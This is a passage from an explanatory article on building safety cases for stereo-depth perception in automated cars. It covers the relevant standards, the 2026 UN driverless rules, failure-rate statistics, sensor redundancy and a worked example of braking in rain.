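| Hand over at full speed, after which the driver brakes to a standstill | 8.6 s, 175 m | The driver isn't watching, or can't see through the dust either |
| Hand over while slowing at 2 m/s², then the same braking | 7.3 s, 128 m | As above, but the car is slower when the driver takes over |
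| Stop in the lane at 3 m/s² | 9.3 s, 129 m | Other drivers may not see the stationary car in time |

All these distances are longer than the reliable range inside the cloud, so the car has to recognise the cloud from outside to slow down before entering it. If the monitor waits for two high scores, the car travels 56 metres before it begins to slow, so it needs to recognise the cloud from about 160 metres away. Only image-quality checks can work that early, because the other signs need an obstacle or a surface to measure. Those other signs can still help once the car is inside, by showing that it is still going too fast.

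The right response also depends on the cause. Slowing down may be enough in dust, since it clears. If a camera has turned out of alignment, the error will last until the camera is recalibrated. The car should then finish the trip at low speed, if radar or another sensor still allows it, and have the camera recalibrated before the next trip.

A car without a driver cannot hand over control, and a handover is unreliable if the driver may be asleep. Starting to slow at the moment of the alert gives an attentive driver more room and leaves the other options available. After four seconds the car has slowed to 71 km/h, and if nobody has responded, it can stop within another 65 metres by braking at 3 m/s². It then stops 160 metres after the alert, and has to steer the whole way using the same perception that triggered the alert.

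## Building the safety argument

By this stage the engineer has braking limits, test results, simulated collisions and a monitor with a measured miss rate. A safety case combines them into a structured argument that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use, so that an assessor who did none of the work can check each step. Standards and regulations specify the topics the argument must cover, but they let the manufacturer choose most of the numbers.

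### What the standards require

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) uses ISO 26262 (2018), ISO 21448 (2022) and ISO/PAS 8800 (2024). The third edition of UL 4600, an American standard, came out in 2023.

| Document | Subject | What the maker of a stereo network has to show |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | A memory error, or a bug that swaps the left and right images, can't lead unnoticed to an unsafe depth |
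| ISO 21448 | Unsafe behaviour without a fault | The network is accurate enough in rain, near glass and in the other conditions it will meet |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Machine learning in road vehicles | Training data, tests and monitoring all trace back to safety requirements |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for driverless vehicles | The argument covers every relevant topic and has passed an independent assessment |

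Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by the severity of the injury, the driver's exposure to the situation and how easily people could avoid the harm. Together, these ratings give an integrity level from ASIL A to ASIL D, or the label QM where ordinary quality management is enough. Higher levels require stricter development. This works for bugs, which engineers can remove, but not for all depth errors. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) gives the example of a requirement to locate a pedestrian 50 metres away to within 1 metre. On the example rig, that is about 0.2 pixels of disparity, and debugging can't make a network that accurate every time.

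A QM rating can also mislead. Abbaspour and colleagues analyse a driver assistance feature that wrongly offers hands-off driving on a road outside its operational design domain. ISO 26262 rates the hazard QM because the driver remains responsible. ISO 21448 still requires an assessment of the remaining risk, since someone could get hurt and the driver might not prevent it. A maker therefore still has to analyse a stereo or scene flow network that serves only a driver assistance system.

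ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas: known and not hazardous (1), known and hazardous (2), unknown and hazardous (3), and unknown and not hazardous (4) (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025, *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*). Approaching a textured van in clear weather belongs in area 1, and approaching a gate with repeating bars belongs in area 2. The aim is to reduce the risk in areas 2 and 3. Verification covers the known hazards, and validation searches for the unknown ones (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026, *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*). A zero-shot test on a new dataset helps with this search, but it can reveal only the hazards in that dataset. Hodge and colleagues instead use a language model to propose rare obstacle layouts for a simulator. This could expose a planner's mistakes, but it would miss the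 effects of reflections and sensor noise that the simulator doesn't reproduce.

ISO/PAS 8800 adds a lifecycle for the learned component, from requirements and data to monitoring on the road. Each safety requirement must link to the data that supports it, and each dataset back to a requirement. A network that uses Depth Anything V2 has a gap in these links because the carmaker has no itemised record of the images used to train Depth Anything V2. Hodge and colleagues point out that ISO/PAS 8800 also leaves open how to verify and quantify the requirements.

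The example requirements from Abbaspour and colleagues show that component targets can easily be inconsistent or too loose for another use. Their module for recognising the operational design domain must be right at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false result in ten hours. At five results a second, ten hours produce 180,000 results, so the 99% limit alone would permit 1,800 false ones. The module also recalibrates the camera when its reprojection error, a measure of calibration error, exceeds 2 pixels. Using that threshold for stereo would allow several times the 0.38 pixels of error permitted in the 100 km/h braking example.

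UL 4600 lists topics that a safety case has to address and leaves the choice of technology and argument to the manufacturer. It sets no minimum accuracy.

### The UN rules of June 2026

A UN vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, as Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules consist of a UN Regulation for approving vehicles, numbered 185 in the draft amendments that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists, and a Global Technical Regulation, which each country has to write into its own law.

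Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, prove that their virtual test tools are credible, record safety-relevant data and keep monitoring the cars after release. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. But the drafts relied more on the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to a March session report on GlobalAutoRegs. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the January draft set no single performance threshold. A carmaker therefore can't expect approval based on one test score.

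Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM expected this within about a month, while a summary in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The dates may refer to different documents, since a UN Regulation normally takes about six months to enter into force. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, which represents motoring organisations, describes the rules as the start of an evolving framework, not definitive validation of the technology.

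### From the vehicle's risk to a target for one component

Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already divided the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for its components. ISO 21448 suggests making that division for higher levels of automation but is vague about how, and ISO 26262 was not designed for components that are sometimes wrong. Without those error rates, nobody can tell whether a stereo network that fails in 1% of rainy approaches is good enough.

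Abbaspour and colleagues work in the other direction, starting with plausible limits for the component. They estimate the resulting risk from tests and tighten the limits until the risk falls below a target, such as one undesired event per million kilometres. This can work, but it still needs a way to estimate the vehicle's risk from component errors, which the BMW framework provides.

Its starting point is a positive risk balance, which means that switching the system on must reduce the average rate of injuries compared with human driving, with a safety factor on top. Engineers then list the hazardous scenarios and give each one a share of the permitted risk. For a brief scenario, the injury rate is

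λ = λ_s × p_b × p_c × p_i

where λ_s is how often the scenario occurs, p_b the probability that the system behaves wrongly, p_c the probability that this leads to a collision and p_i the probability that the collision injures someone. In one of the paper's examples, a vehicle partly blocks the lane once in 50 hours, a missed reaction always causes a collision, and a tenth of collisions are fatal. With a limit of one death in a billion hours, the system may fail in only one encounter in two million.

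The same calculation gives a target for braking in rain. Suppose the whole car may cause one injury in ten million hours and gets a tenth of that for hitting broken-down vehicles in the rain. If it meets such a vehicle once in 1,000 hours and a tenth of collisions injure someone, then

p_b = 10⁻⁸ / (10⁻³ × 1 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁴

The car may fail in one approach in 10,000. That figure includes the planner and the brakes, so perception gets only part of it.

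Next, engineers define a measurable quantity for each uncertain part of the system, such as the distance at which a sensor first locates the obstacle accurately enough. Werling and colleagues keep this quantity continuous because a late detection can still reduce the speed of impact. Track experiments show which conditions affect it. In a simulated comparison, an effect of the obstacle's angle went undetected in 100 runs that changed one factor at a time, but appeared in 96 runs that varied the factors together. A tester who varies rain and darkness separately could likewise miss their combined effect on stereo depth.

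A Bayesian network, a diagram showing which quantities influence others, then links the conditions to the errors and the errors to collisions. It can include common causes, such as rain, which reduces both detection distance and tyre grip. Software draws random scenarios from the network and counts the injuries. The paper's first run of the blocked-lane example gives about 1.1 severe injuries per million hours, seven times the rate assumed for human drivers. The remedy in the example is to limit the car's speed relative to the neighbouring lane, without changing the sensors.

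BMW used the framework for an approved system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The numbers in the paper are illustrative. The authors report that the system performs as expected on the road but publish no data to support this, and they acknowledge that no method can guarantee a complete list of hazards. The framework is the most concrete answer here to how component targets should be set, but its record covers a narrow use, and the traffic-jam system in the paper's example hands control back to the driver when it rains.

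### What failure-free tests prove

If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, it completes n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

This rule gave the 1% limit for 300 clean approaches in the weather tests. Showing that the rain target of one in 10,000 is met takes 30,000 clean approaches.

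The same rule applies to hours. To show directly that the car causes fewer than one injury in ten million hours, its maker would need 30 million hours without an injury. A hundred cars driving day and night would take 34 years. If they caused one injury in that time, the requirement would rise to 47 million hours.

Werling and colleagues estimate failure rates as (failures + 1)/(trials + 2), which is an average over the plausible rates, not an upper limit. After many trials without a failure, this estimate is about a third of the 95% upper bound, so the two million trials they quote for the blocked lane would become six million at 95% confidence.

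Counting video frames as trials can make the evidence look much stronger than it is. If each approach lasts ten seconds at ten frames a second, 300 approaches produce 30,000 frames, and 3/30,000 equals the rain target. But a reflection or a dirty lens tends to spoil all the frames of an approach or none of them. The failure rate per frame is therefore the same as the rate per approach, and it must be estimated from only 300 trials.

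The calculation no longer holds if the mix of driving conditions changes, even when the trials are independent. Suppose six of the 300 approaches (2%) were in heavy rain. Six approaches without a failure are compatible with a failure rate in heavy rain of up to 39%. If the car then moves to a region where 20% of approaches are in heavy rain, its overall failure rate could be about 8%, even though the original test was correct for the region where it was run.

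### When two sensors fail together

Redundancy promises a way round these numbers. If stereo and radar each miss a broken-down vehicle in 1% of approaches and the misses are independent, both miss it in 0.01%, which meets the rain target. Establishing 1% takes only 300 clean approaches per sensor. (The confidence that both bounds hold is about 90%, because each has its own 5% chance of being wrong.)

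If the misses have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both sensors miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

A correlation of only 0.1 raises the joint miss rate from 0.01% to 0.11%. Spray from a lorry could easily cause such a correlation. If heavy spray occurs in 2% of approaches and each sensor then misses 40% of vehicles, each can still have an overall miss rate of 1%. Both sensors would then miss the vehicle in 0.32% of approaches, 32 times the rate if their misses were independent.

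In an example by Werling and colleagues, a car brakes when at least two of its three sensors, a camera, a radar and a lidar, detect an obstacle. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor never misses the obstacle, another misses it once and the third misses it twice. If the sensors fail independently, the estimated failure rate of the vote is 1.1 in 100,000. Establishing that rate by testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 stops without a failure. The estimated rate is still 22 times what the paper allows for the blocked lane. Establishing the permitted rate, again assuming independence, would take roughly 2,450 encounters without a miss for each sensor.

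Radar and lidar software can both have difficulty separating a stationary object, such as the broken-down car in this scenario, from its background, so the paper doesn't assume that their failures are independent. Its framework instead estimates each sensor's performance within the scenario, and in its example the three channels train on separate data. Two stereo networks with the same teacher would be far less independent, and a stereo and a monocular network behind the same wet windscreen would share another cause of failure.

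Redundancy doesn't automatically lower the integrity level that ISO 26262 requires. The standard lets engineers split a strict requirement between two components with lower integrity levels only if each could meet the requirement alone. Werling and colleagues conclude that their sensor channels can't, so every channel keeps its original integrity level.

### Cameras alone, or with radar and lidar

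Tesla is the best-known advocate of driving with cameras alone. Elon Musk has argued that cameras and neural networks should be enough because people drive with eyes and a brain. In August 2025 he also said that radar and lidar make a car less safe, because the software has to choose between sensors when their readings conflict. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, said in 2021, when the company was removing radar, that its vision networks had become so good that noisy radar data was making the combined estimate worse.

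Disagreement between sensors is a real problem. The table assumes that each sensor misses 1% of obstacles and reports a phantom obstacle on 1% of clear roads, and that these errors are independent.

| Rule for braking | Missed obstacles | Phantom braking |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors | 0.01% | 2% |
| Both of two sensors | 2% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three sensors | 0.03% | 0.03% |

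With two sensors, whichever rule the engineer uses to combine them makes one kind of error twice as common. Adding a third allows a majority vote to settle most disagreements, which reduces both kinds of error, so Musk's objection applies more to poor ways of combining sensors than to radar and lidar themselves. The comparison with people shows that images contain enough information for a brain to drive, but not that a given network extracts it. The stereo results in rain suggest that current networks often don't.

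Werling and colleagues argue for extra sensors on grounds of testing as well as physics. Sensors that work on different principles fail for different reasons, and a maker needs far fewer trials to show that each has a modest failure rate than to show that one has an extremely low rate. To meet the rain target, a camera-only car needs 30,000 approaches without a failure, while a car that also has radar needs several hundred, plus good evidence that the two sensors rarely fail together.

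Evidence that the sensors fail independently is hard to get, and without it a maker who adds radar gains less than multiplying the failure rates suggests. A camera-only maker does not need this evidence, but must prove the low failure rate directly or restrict where and how fast the car drives. On these numbers, the safety argument for an obstacle in rain is easier to make with the extra sensor, provided the vote or other rule for combining the sensors also controls phantom braking.

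### Structuring the argument

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, structures the safety argument for a machine-learned component. Its six stages cover the component's role in the car, its safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and a part of the argument. For the stereo network, a safety requirement might limit the error in an obstacle's depth. In the data stage, the team would record every training image and teacher network, and in the deployment stage they would check delay and calibration in the actual car.

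Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, note that AMLAS concentrates on development and offers less for systems that keep learning after release. Applying it also takes much manual work. Engineers usually present the resulting safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram that breaks a goal into smaller goals and attaches evidence to each. The diagram makes gaps easier to see, but engineers can also draw it to justify decisions they have already made.

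Assurance 2.0, from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, is meant to counter that tendency. Alongside claims, arguments and evidence, the safety case records defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false. The maker has to refute each defeater or accept it openly as a remaining risk. The method also limits the steps in the argument to five kinds:

- **Concretion** makes a vague claim specific, for instance by turning "brakes safely in rain" into a speed, a rainfall and a failure rate.
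- **Substitution** replaces a claim with another that is equivalent or more useful.
- **Decomposition** splits a claim into parts.
- **Calculation** derives a number, such as 3/n.
- **Evidence incorporation** attaches a test result.

Substitution deserves the closest scrutiny for a zero-shot network. Citing KITTI results replaces the claim "accurate on the roads where the car will drive" with "accurate on KITTI". Assurance 2.0 calls for a side claim to justify this step. Here, the side claim is that KITTI resembles those roads closely enough, and it needs its own evidence.

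The stated goal is confidence so well founded that no credible new information would overturn it. That seems out of reach for a car that will meet unfamiliar scenes, but the list of defeaters is still useful. Chen and colleagues, from the University of Warwick and the self-driving developer Wayve, add a checklist because Assurance 2.0 has no standard way to ensure the claims are complete. They review each phase of development under six headings borrowed from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. Under measurement, for example, an engineer might notice that nobody has checked the lidar's accuracy in rain.

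### A safety case for braking in rain

The claim is that the car hits a broken-down vehicle in its lane in fewer than one in 10,000 approaches when driving on urban dual carriageways at no more than 50 km/h, in daylight and with rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour.

The car has a radar and the example stereo rig, which runs size H of Lite Any Stereo V2, and either sensor can trigger the brakes. With a total delay of half a second and braking at 4 m/s², the stopping distance is 31 metres. The planner adds a 5-metre margin and starts braking at 36 metres, so the car can still stop in time if the vehicle's estimated disparity is up to 2.2 pixels too small. All the test results in the table are invented except the DrivingStereo score.

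| Supporting claim | Evidence | Counter-evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stereo error on the vehicle stays within 2.2 pixels | 300 track approaches in rain without an unsafe error | D1 of 17.8% in rain on DrivingStereo | The failure rate could still be 1% |
| The radar detects the vehicle when stereo fails | No radar misses in the same 300 approaches | Spray can affect both sensors | Stereo never failed, so the tests didn't show what radar does when it does |
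| The car stops once a sensor detects the vehicle in time | Closed-loop replay of recorded errors, brake tests on a wet track | Standing water and worn tyres reduce grip | Some roads may not allow 4 m/s² |
| The car slows or hands over in heavier rain | Monitor tests with measured rainfall | A cloudburst can begin within seconds | The monitor may react too late |
| The car on the road matches the car on the track | Records of software versions, calibration checks | Camera brackets move with heat and knocks | The cameras may shift between checks |

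The DrivingStereo result is a serious defeater, because nearly a fifth of the pixels were wrong in rain. The maker can answer part of it, because some of the laser labels may be wrong in rain and the score covers every labelled pixel, not just those on the vehicle ahead. The track tests are better evidence for this claim because they measured the error on a vehicle at known distances. But they only cover vehicles and spray like those on the track, so the maker needs to run separate tests approaching a plain white van.

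The network's D1 of 3.3% on KITTI 2015 belongs lower in the safety argument, as a reason for choosing this network over others. It also supports a modest claim that the network can match ordinary road images, though that support is weaker because the network trained on Virtual KITTI 2's copies of KITTI drives. The score is not evidence for the braking claim, because KITTI doesn't test heavy rain and D1 tolerates larger errors than the claim does. At 36 metres, a disparity 2.9 pixels too small counts as correct under D1, but the claim allows at most 2.2 pixels.

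The safety case fails as it stands. If the two sensors each missed 1% of the time, independently, they would both miss once in 10,000 approaches. That would use up the entire allowed failure rate, leaving no margin for failures caused by the planner, the brakes or standing water. A correlation of 0.1 between the misses would make the joint rate 11 times the limit. Both sensors recorded the same 300 approaches, so the tests also put a direct upper bound on the joint miss rate, but only at 1%.

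The maker could collect 30,000 approaches or make the car drive more slowly. At 30 km/h, the stopping distance falls to 13 metres and the permitted disparity error rises to about 11 pixels. If the lower speed also reduced the chance of injury in a collision from 10% to 1%, the permitted failure rate would rise to one in 1,000, which would take 3,000 clean approaches to demonstrate. However, a car driving at 30 km/h on a dual carriageway creates a new hazard for the traffic behind, which needs its own claim in the safety argument. The maker could also leave rain out of the operational design domain, as in BMW's example.

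### After an update, or on new roads

ISO/PAS 8800 requires new approval for any modified AI system before it goes back into use, according to Abbaspour and colleagues. The amount of testing the maker has to repeat depends on the change.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retraining, distillation or pruning | Errors in distance and closing speed for each condition, the simulated drives, the monitor's miss rate |
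| New processor or lower numerical precision | Delay, and a comparison of the outputs with the approved version |
| New camera, lens or bracket | All recordings that used the old one, and the calibration tests |
| New region | The list of hazards, how often each scenario occurs, and independent approaches on local roads |
| New weather | Braking limits for the available grip, track tests, joint sensor failures and the monitor |

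Recordings make the work in the first two rows practical. Werling and colleagues store the raw sensor data from each track experiment together with the true positions, so engineers can run every new software version on the recorded approaches. Repeating the 300 approaches of the rain case on a computer would take minutes. Engineers still have to repeat a sample of approaches on the track, as they do when they replay recorded errors in the simulator.

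The recordings also stop being an independent test if developers study the failures and retrain until those failures disappear. Werling and colleagues recommend restricting developers' access to the validation data. A maker that frequently updates its system also needs a supply of new recordings.

The UN rules now require monitoring on the road to continue after approval. In BMW's example, a team reviews every emergency stop manoeuvre in the fleet around the clock and can switch the system off on stretches of road where incidents cluster. Monitoring can catch hazards that the tests missed, but frequent updates limit how much evidence of safety the driving provides. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day covers 3.65 million hours a year. If the network is replaced every two months, each version gets about 610,000 hours. Even if no car causes an injury in that time, the injury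 rate could still be as high as about one in 200,000 hours, some 50 times the target of one in ten million. The maker can count hours from earlier versions only by showing that the update could not have introduced new failures, which is difficult when retraining may have changed every weight in the network.
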